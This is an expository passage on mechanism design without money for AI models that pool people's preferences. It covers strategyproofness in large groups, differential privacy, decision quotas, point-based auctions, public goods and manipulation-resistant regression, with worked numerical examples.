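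Partial Allocation avoids this problem, because multiplying all of Ana's values by ten wouldn't change her share or anyone else's. In *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem*, Lin, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) argue that comparing different people's utilities isn't meaningful without money, so they measure each person against their own benchmark. If Ana's fair share of a laboratory instrument is one day in five, her benchmark is the value of having it on the 20% of days when she needs it most. This works for things that people take turns using. But everyone in an office shares one temperature at the same time, so the assistant can't work out how much welfare they lose under the median without deciding how much weight to give Carla's discomfort relative to Ana's.

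## Does a large population make misreporting pointless?

Suppose 1,000 people share one chatbot setting that runs from 0 to 1, such as how cautious the chatbot should be, and the company averages their requests. One person can move the average by at most 1/1,000, so they can gain little by misreporting. But exaggerating takes no effort, since anyone who wants more caution than the average can simply request 1.

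Suppose 600 of these people want 0.8 and the other 400 want 0.1. If everyone reports honestly, the average is 0.52. If one of the 600 reports 1 instead, the average rises by only 0.0002, to 0.5202, but if all 600 do so, it rises by 0.12, to 0.64. If the other 400 respond by reporting 0, the average falls to 0.6.

Averaging therefore never becomes fully strategyproof, however large the group. The remaining gain from lying won't outweigh a dislike of lying or the effort of finding a good lie. It matters more when the best lie is obvious and people don't mind telling it. A labeler who cares how a chatbot talks to 100 million strangers might value even a shift of 0.0002 quite highly.

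### Strategyproofness in the large

Size does more for honesty when a mechanism gives each person something different, such as a school place or a time slot. Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, propose a test for such mechanisms. Write f(t, x) for what a person who reports t receives when the other n − 1 people report x. A mechanism is *strategyproof in the large* if, for every ε > 0 and every probability distribution in which each type has some chance of occurring, there is a group size beyond which

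E[u(f(t, x))] ≥ E[u(f(r, x))] − ε

for every true type t and false report r. The expectation is over the others' reports, drawn independently from that distribution.

| Condition | What the others may report | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|
| Strategyproof | Anything | None |
| Approximately strategyproof | Anything | At most a stated ε |
| Strategyproof in the large | Independent draws from any distribution that includes every type | Shrinks to nothing as the group grows |
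| Bayesian version of honesty | Honest reports from one distribution that everyone knows | None on average |

Bond auctions show why it helps to average over the others' reports. In a uniform-price auction, all winners pay the same price, the highest at which demand covers the supply. Suppose there are two bonds per bidder, and everyone except Carla bids for two at $100. If Carla also asks for two, the price is $100. If she asks for one, demand falls one bond short and the price drops to zero. This works even with a million bidders, so the auction isn't even approximately strategyproof. But Carla would have to know everyone's bids exactly. If she knows only how bids are distributed, the chance that her bid sets the price shrinks towards zero as the auction grows, so the auction passes the test.

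In a pay-as-bid auction, winners pay whatever they bid, so bidders can gain by understating their values no matter how many others take part. If a bond is worth $100 to Carla and bids above $90 usually win, she should bid $91. When she wins, she pays $9 less per bond than if she had bid her true value, and she only needs to know the usual price to do this.

The Boston mechanism, a common way of assigning children to schools, fails for a similar reason and involves no money. In the simplified version that Azevedo and Budish analyze, each family names one school. A school with too many applicants holds a lottery, and the losers get a leftover place. Suppose Carla's family values school X at 1, school Y at 0.7 and a leftover place at 0. X has room for 20% of the children, but half the families name it, so an applicant has a 40% chance. Y has room for everyone who names it. Honestly naming X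 is worth 0.4 on average, while naming Y is worth 0.7. The 0.3 gain from misreporting doesn't shrink as the city grows, because the odds depend only on proportions.

In both failures, an honest person envies somebody who reported something else. The honest bidder envies the one who got the same bond for $91, and the family that named X envies the families that named Y. Azevedo and Budish prove that a mechanism is strategyproof in the large if it treats everyone by the same rules and creates no such envy. They split the gain from a lie into two parts. The first is the benefit of receiving what people who make the false report receive, which can't be positive if nobody envies them. The second comes from changing the overall pattern of reports, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of people. A hundred times as many people therefore cuts the limit on the gain to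 about a tenth. If people envy only those with better lottery numbers, the proven rate is slower, and the same reduction takes about 10,000 times as many people.

The test also seems to identify the mechanisms that cause trouble in practice, since Azevedo and Budish cite evidence of harmful misreporting for every mechanism they classify as failing. The Wharton School assigns courses with a mechanism that passes, and tells students in its training manual that one person among 1,600 can't influence the clearing prices.

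### Converting other mechanisms

Azevedo and Budish also show how to turn many mechanisms that fail into ones that pass. In the new mechanism, people report their types. The mechanism treats the distribution of reports as the one everyone faces, computes the old mechanism's equilibrium for that distribution, and plays each person's part in it. In the school example, families would report how much they value each place. The mechanism would then compute the odds of admission and name the best school for each family given those odds, which is Y for Carla's family. A false report would hardly change the odds and might get the family a worse school.

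The Bayesian revelation principle requires the designer to know what people believe about each other. Here the designer doesn't need that knowledge, because they estimate the distribution from the reports. If other families lie, the mechanism computes the odds from their lies, which are the odds Carla's family actually faces.

The theorem requires the old mechanism's results to change gradually as beliefs and reports change. It also covers equilibria in which everyone knows the distribution of types, and the new mechanism matches the old one's results only approximately, in large groups. Azevedo and Budish acknowledge that families may find such a mechanism opaque and struggle to put numbers on their preferences. An assistant could probably help with the numbers, but it would still have to persuade people that it is acting well on their behalf.

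### A condition that every vote passes

When everyone shares one decision, such as the temperature, strategyproofness in the large excludes almost no rules. Everyone gets the same outcome, so nobody can envy anyone else's, and any rule that treats people alike passes. Averaging the reports passes, and so does picking the dish the fewest people want. One report among many hardly affects the result, so honest reports, lies and random answers all do about equally well.

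Azevedo and Budish recognize this problem and suggest a stricter test, which also requires that, for each type, honesty remain clearly better than at least one lie under at least one distribution, however large the group. The auctions and school mechanisms that pass the original test also pass this one, but votes fail it. The test is therefore useful for an assistant that allocates meeting rooms or computer time, but not for one that sets a thermostat or the tone of a shared model. For these shared decisions, it is more useful to ask how fast the gain from misreporting shrinks and how a designer can reduce it.

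### Limiting each person's influence

*Differential privacy* is a guarantee that the published result of a calculation reveals little about any one person's data. McSherry and Talwar point out in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that it also limits what anyone can gain by lying, because the result barely depends on any one person's report.

A randomized mechanism is ε-differentially private if changing one person's report multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, give a short proof of what this means for honesty. Let s be a result, and let a person's utility u(s) lie between 0 and 1. Then

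E[u | lie] = Σ P(s | lie) u(s) ≤ e^ε Σ P(s | honest) u(s) = e^ε E[u | honest]

Subtracting E[u | honest] from both sides shows that a person can gain at most (e^ε − 1) × E[u | honest] by lying. Since expected utility can't exceed 1, this is at most e^ε − 1. For ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.0513, or about 5% of the difference between the worst possible result and the best. If honesty gives the person an expected utility of 0.5, the limit is 0.0256. These limits hold without payments, whatever the shape of people's preferences.

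McSherry and Talwar's *exponential mechanism* achieves this for almost any goal. Suppose people score each dish from 0 to 1, and let q be a dish's total score. The mechanism picks a dish with probability proportional to e^(εq/2), so dishes with higher totals are more likely to win. It works well only if many people take part. With ε = 0.05, ten people who all give pizza 1 and noodles 0 would still get noodles 44% of the time. If 1,000 people give pizza a total of 550 and noodles 450, pizza wins 92% of the time.

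A general bound in Pai and Roth's survey *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) shows how many people the mechanism may need. With ten dishes and the same ε, the winning dish's total is within 212 points of the highest total at least 95% of the time. This guarantees nothing for 100 people, because no dish can get more than 100 points, but for 10,000 people, 212 points is only about 2% of the highest possible total.

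Voting rules can use the same kind of compromise. In *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, Birrell and Pass prove that every deterministic voting rule has a randomized approximation that is approximately strategyproof. Gibbard's theorems don't rule this out, because people can still gain a little by lying.

### Lying is nearly optimal too

Differential privacy limits the effect of any change to a report, so it also limits what people lose by lying. Nissim and colleagues object that honesty may then have no advantage over any other report. Honesty can even do slightly worse. If Carla prefers pizza to noodles, scoring pizza 1 and noodles 0 always makes pizza more likely to be chosen than honest scores in between would.

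Nissim and colleagues show how much harm this can do. A seller uses the exponential mechanism to choose between charging $0.50 and $1 for a digital product, based on what buyers say they would pay. Every buyer would pay slightly more than $1, but saying $0.50 is a dominant strategy because it makes the lower price more likely. If every buyer says $0.50, the seller will probably charge that and lose half the possible revenue. As with averaging, the guarantee limits the effect of each lie but not the combined effect of all the lies.

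They fix the mechanism by adding a small chance that a lie hurts the liar. Suppose an assistant sets the temperatures of two rooms, and everyone works in one of them. Most of the time, it uses the exponential mechanism and people choose their own room. Occasionally, it sets the rooms to two neighboring temperatures at random and sends each person to the one closer to their reported ideal. Nobody's report affects those temperatures, so a lie can only put the liar in the wrong room. If the expected loss from this is larger than the most a liar could gain under the exponential mechanism, honesty is a strictly dominant strategy.

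The loss of accuracy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, apart from a slowly growing logarithm. This is an advantage over the strategyproof rules for two rooms described earlier, whose worst-case ratios don't approach 1 as the group grows. But the guarantee is weak unless the population is very large. On a dial from 10 to 30 degrees with two-degree steps, the formula guarantees an average distance within 4.4 degrees of the minimum for a million people, and within 0.5 degrees for 100 million. These are worst-case bounds, so the actual loss may well be much smaller, but an office has too few people to rely on them.

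The repair also requires people to do something individually after the decision, such as choosing a room. If everyone shares one room, the assistant can't penalize a liar by sending them to the wrong one. It could instead occasionally draw one person and follow their report, as a random dictatorship does. But in a group of n people, each person's chance of being drawn is at most 1/n. For the proof to work, ε would have to shrink just as fast, and the exponential mechanism would then favor the best option over the worst by odds of at most 1.28 to 1, however many people took part. For a shared choice among several dishes, the repair therefore loses almost all the expected benefit of a large population.

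### How often could anyone gain?

Even without any added randomness, a large group might make opportunities to lie so rare that nobody bothers to look for them. The theorem by Mossel and Rácz described earlier puts a lower limit on how rare they can be. It builds on one in *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009), which covers deterministic rules for choosing among at least four options that treat all the options alike, and assumes that every ranking is equally likely. Let δ be the smallest share of situations in which the rule's result would have to change to turn it into a dictatorship. With n voters and m options, the share of situations in which somebody could gain by lying is at least

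δ² / (10⁴ n³ m³⁰)

For 1,000 voters, four options and δ = 0.5, this bound is about 2 × 10⁻³². Like Mossel and Rácz's bound, it is too small to use as an estimate, but doubling the number of voters only divides it by 8, whereas an exponential bound might halve with every added voter. No rule of this kind can therefore make opportunities to lie exponentially rare as the number of voters grows.

The later theorem by Mossel and Rácz also covers rules that favor some options, which matters for assistants. A search engine in child-safe mode, for example, may never pick certain pages. But the theorem's bound is much weaker, and falls with the 67th power of the number of voters. Mossel and Rácz say that they didn't try to find the best numbers, so neither theorem is evidence that manipulation is rare. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) cites research that finds opportunities to manipulate relatively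 common, and easy to compute for a voter who knows everyone else's preferences.

One voter's influence inevitably declines somewhat as the population grows. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most first choices wins, one voter can change the result only if the leading options are tied or a single vote apart. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, note that the share of such cases shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. With three options and random rankings, a normal approximation gives a share of roughly 15% for 100 voters and 1.5% for 10,000. Misreporting under plurality therefore has a small chance of a large gain, while misreporting under averaging is almost certain to bring a tiny gain. Voters who can't predict a near tie have little reason to lie under plurality,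 but under averaging they only need to know which side of the result they are on.

Real votes aren't random, so the true share could be higher or lower. If 70% of a large group always put pizza first, no single lie can change a plurality vote. If two dishes are always nearly tied, chances to gain by lying are common and everyone knows it. Friedgut and colleagues point out that no such theorem could hold for every distribution of votes, because people might happen to have only preferences that leave nobody able to gain by lying.

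### Small groups, coordinated groups and false accounts

Whether misreporting is pointless depends on how many people influence the same decision. An assistant with 100 million users may serve households of three, where one person can sway an average as much as Carla could in the office. Personalization can also reduce the number of people who influence each decision, for example if a company trains a separate version of a model for each town. In RLHF, a person's influence also depends on how the comparisons are divided among labelers. A labeler who supplies a tenth of them has far more influence than one of a thousand who contribute equally.

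People who lie as a group can have influence that each of them lacks alone. Under averaging, 50 of 1,000 people can move the result by up to 0.05. Differential privacy gives some protection, because its guarantee weakens gradually as the group grows. Pai and Roth explain that changing k reports multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^(kε). For ε = 0.05, this limits each member's gain to 0.65 in a group of ten. For 14 people the limit exceeds 1, so it no longer rules out any gain. Limiting the gain to about 5% for groups of 100 requires an ε of about 0.0005. With ten dishes, guaranteeing a loss of only 2% would then take about a million people instead of 10,000. A popular chatbot can reach that many people, but a company's staff canteen cannot.

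The 600 people who wanted a more cautious chatbot had this effect without needing to coordinate, because they all had the same reason to say 1. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large population, but lies don't when they all point the same way.

One person with k accounts has the same influence as a group of k people. False accounts can shift even the median, as they did with the thermostat, and the shift can be large in a divided group. In the chatbot example, 600 people want 0.8 and 400 want 0.1, so the median is 0.8. Someone who adds 201 false accounts asking for 0.1 lowers it to 0.1. Under averaging, the same number of accounts asking for 0 would lower the result only from 0.52 to 0.43. When opinion is split into two camps, the median therefore resists exaggeration better than averaging does but is more vulnerable to false accounts.

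## Can budgets of points or linked decisions replace money?

Carla can claim every day that the temperature matters a great deal to her, because she loses nothing by exaggerating. If she could say so on only half the days, she would have to save the claim for days when it was true. An assistant that makes many decisions for the same people can ration such claims or give people a limited budget of points to spend.

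### Fifty important evenings

Suppose an assistant picks one of two films for Ana and Ben on each of 100 evenings. Each is equally likely to prefer either film. On any evening, each person is also equally likely to care a lot, in which case seeing their preferred film is worth 2 units of utility to them, or a little, in which case it is worth 1. If Ana and Ben disagree, the assistant is meant to follow whoever cares more, and to flip a coin if they care equally.

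The assistant can't find out on a single evening who cares more, because both people would say they care a lot. It would settle every disagreement with a coin flip, and each person could expect 112.5 units over the 100 evenings, compared with 118.75 if it followed the stronger preference.

Now suppose each person must call exactly 50 of the 100 evenings important. If Ana can't predict Ben's tastes or labels, calling an evening important raises her chance of seeing her film from 62.5% to 87.5%. That increase is worth 0.5 units when she cares a lot and 0.25 when she cares a little. Moving a label from an evening she cares a lot about to one she cares a little about therefore lowers her expected total by 0.25 units.

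*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) extends this to any decision that people face many times. Each person has a quota for reporting each preference, equal to how often they are expected to hold it, and the assistant applies its target rule as if the reports were true. The target rule must be efficient on average, meaning that no other rule would raise one person's expected utility without lowering someone else's. As the number of decisions grows, being as honest as the quotas allow becomes an equilibrium, and every equilibrium gives people nearly the utility the target rule would. A person who is as honest as the quotas allow also gets nearly that much whatever the others do.

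Groups gain almost nothing by lying together. With three or more people, ensuring this requires an extra check, in which the assistant replaces a group's reports with random ones if they line up suspiciously with someone else's.

The theorem assumes that preferences are independent across people and across decisions. If Ana knows that Ben always wants the same film she does on Saturdays, she will call Saturdays unimportant however much she cares about them, and save her "important" labels for evenings when he might disagree. The quota rule is therefore not strategyproof.

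### Wrong quotas and forced lies

Ana will rarely care a lot on exactly 50 of the 100 evenings. If she cares a lot on 54, she has to mislabel four of them. On average, the quota forces about 4 false labels in 100 evenings and about 40 in 10,000, so the share of false labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions.

With more than two labels, one mismatch can cause several lies. Suppose Ana must use the labels "low", "medium" and "high" once each over three evenings, but two evenings matter little to her and one matters moderately. She could tell just one lie, by calling a minor evening "high". But she does better by telling two, calling the moderate evening "high" and a minor one "medium". *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) calls this a "cascade of lies". Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) had defined near-honesty as telling the fewest possible lies. *Comment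 on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) showed that this bound was too strict, but that the theorem holds with a looser one because the share of lies still vanishes.

The designer must also know how often each person holds each preference. If Ana cares a lot on 70% of evenings, a quota of 50% forces her to mislabel about 20 evenings in every 100, and adding more evenings won't help. Ball and Kattwinkel measure the harm using the example of a doctor who must choose among three medications under a quota. With a correct quota and 200 patients, at most 10% of patients can expect to get the wrong medication. With many patients and a quota that is one percentage point too low for one medication, fewer than 2% do. Small errors in the quota therefore do limited harm, but an assistant that has just started working with Ana could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points.

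### Votes and credits that people can save

Storable votes, proposed by the economist Alessandra Casella, don't require a known distribution. Each voter gets a fixed number of votes to spread over several issues. Jackson and Sonnenschein say this scheme prompted their own work, and note that in some cases it has an equilibrium that improves on voting on each issue separately.

If every extra vote raises the chance of winning by the same amount, though, a voter should put all their votes on the issue they care about most. Quadratic voting corrects this by requiring v² credits for v votes. Suppose Ana has 100 credits and values winning one issue at 3 and another at 4. Her best choice is 6 votes on the first, which use 36 credits, and 8 on the second, which use the other 64. Her votes are then proportional to how much she values each issue. They would not be if the outcome of one issue were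 already certain, because she would use her credits on the other.

### Auctions with points

When people take turns using something, an assistant can auction each turn for an artificial currency, meaning points with no value outside the mechanism. Suppose four people share a fast computer for 1,000 hours, only one of them can use it each hour, and their needs vary independently from hour to hour.

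1. Each person starts with a budget in proportion to their fair share. With equal shares, each gets 250 of 1,000 points.
2. Every hour, each person sees how much they need the computer and bids any amount up to the points they have left.
3. The highest bidder gets the hour and loses the points they bid. The others keep theirs.
4. After the last hour, leftover points are worthless.

Researchers usually judge such auctions by *ideal utility*, the benchmark used earlier for the laboratory instrument. Ana's ideal utility is the value she would get if her fair share consisted of the 250 hours she values most. If her values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, those hours are worth 0.875 each on average, so her ideal utility is 0.875 × 0.25 = 0.219 per hour, averaged over all the hours. Taking turns would give her 0.125.

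Artur Gorokh, Siddhartha Banerjee and Krishnamurthy Iyer proved that anyone can secure about half of their ideal utility in a long auction, even if everyone else conspires against them. Ana can do this by bidding 2 points whenever an hour is in the best quarter of her hours. The others can't see when she needs the computer, so to block her they have to spend at least 2 points an hour, and with 750 points they can do that for at most 375 hours. On average, that leaves at least 156 of her best 250 hours unblocked, and she has enough points to win 125 of them.

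If Ana's bids are predictable, the others know how much they need to bid to beat her. *Online Resource Sharing* (Lin, Hall and colleagues, 2025) therefore has her draw her bid at random between 0 and 1 + √2 (about 2.41) points in the hours she values most. This guarantees her 2 − √2, or 59%, of her ideal utility. In the worst case, her share is small, so the others together have almost 1 point per hour. If they bid 1 every hour, she outbids them 59% of the time. If they bid 2.41 to be sure of winning, they run out of points after 41% of the hours.

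No strategy that always draws its bids from the same distribution can secure more than 60% of a person's ideal utility in this auction. Lin, Fikioris and colleagues (2025) exceeded this limit in *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* by removing the choice of bid. People only say whether they want the hour, and the assistant picks at random among those who do. If k people ask, the winner gives up 8/3 × k/(k + 1) points, which is 1.33 for a lone asker, 1.78 when two people ask and 2 when three do. A higher charge would make others use more points to block Ana, but it would also use up her own points faster. With this charge, she secures 62.5% of her ideal utility by asking for every hour that is in her best quarter, whether or not she runs out of points.

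This is close to the limit for any mechanism. Suppose each of the four people needs the computer in a random quarter of the hours and has no use for it otherwise. In 32% of hours nobody needs it, so on average they can get at most 68% of their ideal utility. For large groups, the limit falls to 1 − 1/e, about 63%.

Letting computing jobs wait can raise the limit, because fewer hours go to waste if a job can run tomorrow instead of today. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (Lin, Onyeze and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule for such jobs. Each person reports how many high-value jobs they have waiting, and the rule picks at random among those who report any. For each pair of people, it also tracks how much one's reports have reduced the other's expected service. Anyone who goes too far into debt must report zero for a while. Over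 a long run, each person can secure nearly the best share of ideal utility that a fully informed planner could guarantee, and that share approaches 100% as jobs can wait longer.

### Csóka's fair floor

Ideal utility ignores the fact that other people have needs too. Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, uses a benchmark that takes this into account. With equal shares, imagine that the other three users were copies of Ana, with the same range of needs but independent from hour to hour, and that the computer always went to whoever valued it most. Ana's *fair floor* is her quarter of the resulting value. For a person with share α, the general formula is

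φ(α, D) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) u^(1/α − 1) du

where D is the distribution of the person's values and Q(u) is the value that a fraction u of their values fall below. For values spread evenly from 0 to 1, Q(u) = u and the floor is α/(1 + α). With four equal users, this is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 per hour. The copies give the same answer, since the highest of four such values averages 0.8.

In September 2026, Csóka proved that in the ordinary points auction, each person can secure their floor in the long run, even if others conspire against them. The table compares this with the earlier guarantees for one of four equal users. In the last column, the computer is worth 1 to the user in a random quarter of the hours and 0 in the rest.

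| Long-run guarantee per hour | Values spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Worth 1 in a quarter of hours |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Half of ideal utility | 0.109 | 0.125 |
| Random bids (59%) | 0.128 | 0.146 |
| Competitive subsidies (62.5%) | 0.137 | 0.156 |
| Csóka's floor | 0.2 | 0.171 |
| Ideal utility, for comparison | 0.219 | 0.25 |

If Ana's needs are spread evenly, a guarantee of half her ideal utility is less than she would get by taking turns. Such a guarantee is useful only for people whose needs are rare and urgent. Csóka's floor is better than taking turns in both cases, and in the last column it equals the 68% limit.

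At any equilibrium of a long auction, everyone gets at least about their floor, since they could otherwise switch to the strategy that secures it. A companion paper, *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025), proves that no way of allocating the item could give every person more than 1.283 times their floor. Even an assistant that knew everyone's true preferences could therefore improve everyone's result by at most 28.3%. This measure of efficiency doesn't add up different people's utilities, so it doesn't require a common scale.

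### When everyone can use the result

A research report that an assistant compiles can serve a whole team, unlike a computer, which serves one person at a time. This gives team members a new reason to understate how much they value the report, which economists call free-riding. Suppose a report requires 1 point, Ana and Ben each value it at 0.8 points, and the assistant divides the charge in proportion to the values they state. If both are honest, each spends 0.5 points. If Ana says 0.2, the stated values still cover the charge, but she spends only 0.2 points and Ben spends 0.8.

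The assistant can prevent people from understating what the report is worth to them if it can withhold the report from those who don't contribute enough points. For example, it could look for the largest group whose members would all contribute an equal share of the points needed, and give the report only to them. If Ana says 0.2, she falls short of the half point she would need to split the report with Ben, and Ben won't contribute the full point alone, so she gets nothing.

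Withholding can also waste value. If three people value the report at 0.99, 0.49 and 0.33 times its cost, no group of them can split the cost equally without someone contributing more than the report is worth to them. The assistant therefore doesn't compile it, even though its total value is 1.81 times the cost. With n people, the loss from such a rule can approach Hₙ − 1 times the cost, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 0.83 times the cost for three people.

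Onyeze, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria*, turn such one-time rules into a repeated mechanism with points. Each person gets a budget in proportion to their share. They report their value divided by a fixed number, chosen so that their points last until the end. Onyeze and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could do this scaling for each person. The result is an approximate equilibrium close to the *core*, the set of outcomes in which no group could take its own share of the capacity and make all its members better off. Here, by doing this, a group could multiply every member's utility by at most about Hₙ, which is 2.08 for four people.

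This guarantee covers one equilibrium, but there are others. If Ben spends his points too fast, Ana may do best to overspend too, because he will have none left to contribute alongside hers later. The mechanism also needs a way to exclude people. An assistant can keep a report or a recording from Carla, but it can't give her a different temperature from everyone else in the room. For a shared thermostat, linked decisions look more promising than this mechanism, as long as the assistant knows how often each person cares a lot.

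### Food banks, courses and chips

Feeding America, a network of more than 200 US food banks, uses points to allocate donated food. It used to offer food to its members in turn, but in 2005 it gave them a currency called shares and let them bid for truckloads. Canice Prendergast, an economist who helped design the system, estimated in 2022 that the change raised the value of the food to the food banks by 21%. Small food banks got 72% more food per client than large ones, so they don't seem to have lost out to better-equipped bidders. The estimate relies on the food banks' bids, so it can't show whether those bids accurately reflected their needs.

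Many business schools give students points to bid for courses. The Wharton School replaced such an auction with Course Match, in which students state how much they value each course and software spends an artificial budget for them. Eric Budish, Gérard Cachon and colleagues, who built it, reported on two semesters of use with about 1,700 students. Surveys showed large gains in satisfaction and perceived fairness over the auction. This is encouraging evidence for letting software do the bidding, although satisfied students haven't necessarily reported their preferences accurately.

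*Quota Marketplace* (2026) describes a credit market that Google uses to ration the chips on which it trains machine-learning models. Prices change with demand. Administrators set the total purchasing power of each business unit, and each unit divides its credits among its teams.

### Honest reports or only good outcomes

Points can lead to good decisions without revealing what people want. Csóka's 2025 mechanism asks people to report their values, but he writes that "none of this implies that we expect truthful reporting". Honest reporting guarantees a person a minimum outcome, but some other report may do better. The 50%, 59% and 62.5% guarantees also concern only what a person can secure. With competitive subsidies, if everyone asks only for their best hours, they finish with points left over, so each could gain by asking more often. Raising prices by about 2% makes this strategy an approximate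 equilibrium among people with equal shares, but lowers the guarantee to 61%.

For an assistant that wants to learn about people as well as serve them, the difference matters. In the computer example, the bid that secures Csóka's floor works out at roughly

value × (1 + share of remaining points) × remaining points / remaining hours

where "remaining points" means everyone's. At the start, an hour worth 0.8 to Ana calls for a bid of 1 point. If she later holds a tenth of the remaining points, and there is one point left per hour, the same need calls for 0.88. An assistant that treated her bids as a record of her needs would conclude that she had come to need the computer less.

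*Multiagent Mechanism Design Without Money* (Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun, 2019) describes a mechanism that gets honest reports by tracking how much future utility each person has been promised. In each round, people report how much they value the item. A higher report raises their chance of getting it now and lowers their promised utility from later rounds, by just enough to make honesty an equilibrium in every round. With two people, the welfare loss shrinks in proportion to 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to the next round relative to the current one. The loss from a quota shrinks no faster than the square root of 1 − β. If β rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the mechanism's loss falls to about a hundredth of its previous size, while a quota's falls to about a tenth at best.

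This precision again depends on knowing the distribution of everyone's values, and Lin and colleagues point out that a designer without payments is unlikely to know it. The designer of an assistant can therefore aim for honest reports if there is good information about its users, but will otherwise probably have to settle for guarantees about outcomes.

### Where points fall short

Many of these guarantees need more decisions than most groups will ever make together. For values spread evenly from 0 to 1, Csóka's proof allows a total shortfall of 72 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T) over T rounds. After 1,000 hourly rounds, the floor adds up to 200 and the permitted shortfall is 539, so the theorem guarantees nothing. It first guarantees more than taking turns after about 9,300 rounds, a little over a year of hourly decisions. The true shortfall may be much smaller, but taking turns is probably better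 for a team that books one dinner a month.

Any fixed budget causes problems in the last rounds. If Ana has eight "important" labels left for the last ten evenings, she will use them on evenings she hardly cares about. Someone who has saved too many points will likewise outbid people with greater needs. Both problems matter less as the number of rounds grows.

Bidding well is also hard. To secure the floor, Ana needs to know how her needs vary, how many hours remain and what share of the points she holds. A personal assistant could do the calculation, and she would have no reason to mislead it because it would bid only for her. Yes-or-no questions, as used in competitive subsidies, are simpler, but she still has to judge whether an hour is in her best quarter before she has seen them all.

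Unequal needs are the hardest problem to fix. Cai, Li and Wu (2026) point out in *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* that points show how strongly a person prefers one thing to another, but not how strong their needs are overall. If Carla's needs are ten times as great as Ana's in every hour, their bids look the same. With a single item and no later use for points, everyone will bid all their points, however little they need the item. Requiring people to give up time for an item can reveal these differences, but that time is wasted. Cai and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of preferences over several items, the better of the two methods, points or wasted time, always achieves at least 26% of the best possible welfare after subtracting the waste, while either one alone can achieve almost none of it.

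The designer can give Carla a larger budget, as Google's administrators do for some business units. But if the assistant sets budgets by asking people how much they need, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. It has to base budgets on something people can't easily misreport, such as a doctor's note or the size of a team.

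## Can a system that learns from labels remove the gain from false labels?

An assistant can't ask people about every decision, so it often learns a general rule from labeled examples and applies it to new cases. Search companies, for example, pay people to score how well web pages match a query, then train their ranking on the scores. *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) gives the example of an animal lover who scores the carmaker's website very low for the query "Jaguar" so that pages about the cat move up. In the paper's model, each person holds some data points, has a private view of the right label for each, and wants the fitted model to agree with that view. The inputs are public, so people can lie only about the labels. The designer wants the lowest average error over everyone's points.

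### One label each

Suppose an assistant sets the length of meetings by booking the same number of minutes for every agenda item. It learns that number from three people, who each care about one weekly meeting.

| Person | Agenda items | Minutes wanted | Least squares, all honest | Least squares, Carla says 42 | Least absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| Ben | 2 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 10 |
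| Carla | 2 | 24 | 16 | 24 | 10 |

Least squares, the usual method, minimizes the sum of squared errors. A label then has more influence on the model the further it is from the prediction, so Carla gets exactly the 24 minutes she wants by asking for 42. If the assistant minimizes the sum of absolute errors instead, a label has the same influence at any distance. Carla's 24 is already above the prediction of 10, so raising it changes nothing, and lowering it can only shorten her meeting. When the model is a single constant, least squares gives the average of the labels and the absolute-error method gives the median, as with the thermostat.

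Dekel and colleagues prove that minimizing absolute error is strategyproof, even against groups, when each person holds one point and any blend of two allowed models is also allowed. Suppose a group lies, the model changes, and none of the liars is worse off. We can assume each liar reported the new model's prediction, since that would produce the same fit. If we blend a little of the new model into the original, each liar's prediction moves equally far toward their false label and their true one, so the total error changes by the same amount on either set of labels. The original model had the lowest error on the true labels, so the blend can't have a lower error on the false ones either. But if the new model had a lower error on the false labels than the original, the blend would too. The two models must therefore tie, and a fixed tie-breaking rule would have picked the same one both times.

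Few other ways of measuring error seem to have this property. If the penalty is strictly convex and its slope grows without limit, as with squared error, somebody can gain by lying whenever the model can't fit every possible set of labels. Penalties that grow more slowly than the distance can fail too. Suppose four people want 1, 2, 4 and 6, and the assistant picks the single number that minimizes the sum of the square roots of its distances from their labels. If everyone is honest, it picks 2. If the last person says 4 instead of 6, it picks 4, which is closer to what that person wants.

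### Several labels each

Someone who gives several labels can gain by falsifying one of them if that brings the result closer to their other preferences. Suppose an assistant learns how formal its emails should be, from 0 to 1, and uses the single level with the smallest total absolute error across all labels. Ana's honest labels for three emails are 1, 1 and 0, and Ben's for three others are 0, 0 and 1. Every level from 0 to 1 has the same total error, and the tie-breaking rule picks 0. If Ana instead labels all three of her emails 1, the level becomes 1, and her average error, measured against her honest labels, falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

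Dekel and colleagues repair this with a mechanism they call "project-and-fit":

1. Fit a model to each person's labels separately.
2. Replace each person's labels with the predictions of their own model.
3. Fit one model to all the new labels.

The mechanism changes Ana's labels to 1, 1 and 1 for her, much as a direct mechanism plays each person's best strategy for them, so she gains nothing more by changing the labels herself.

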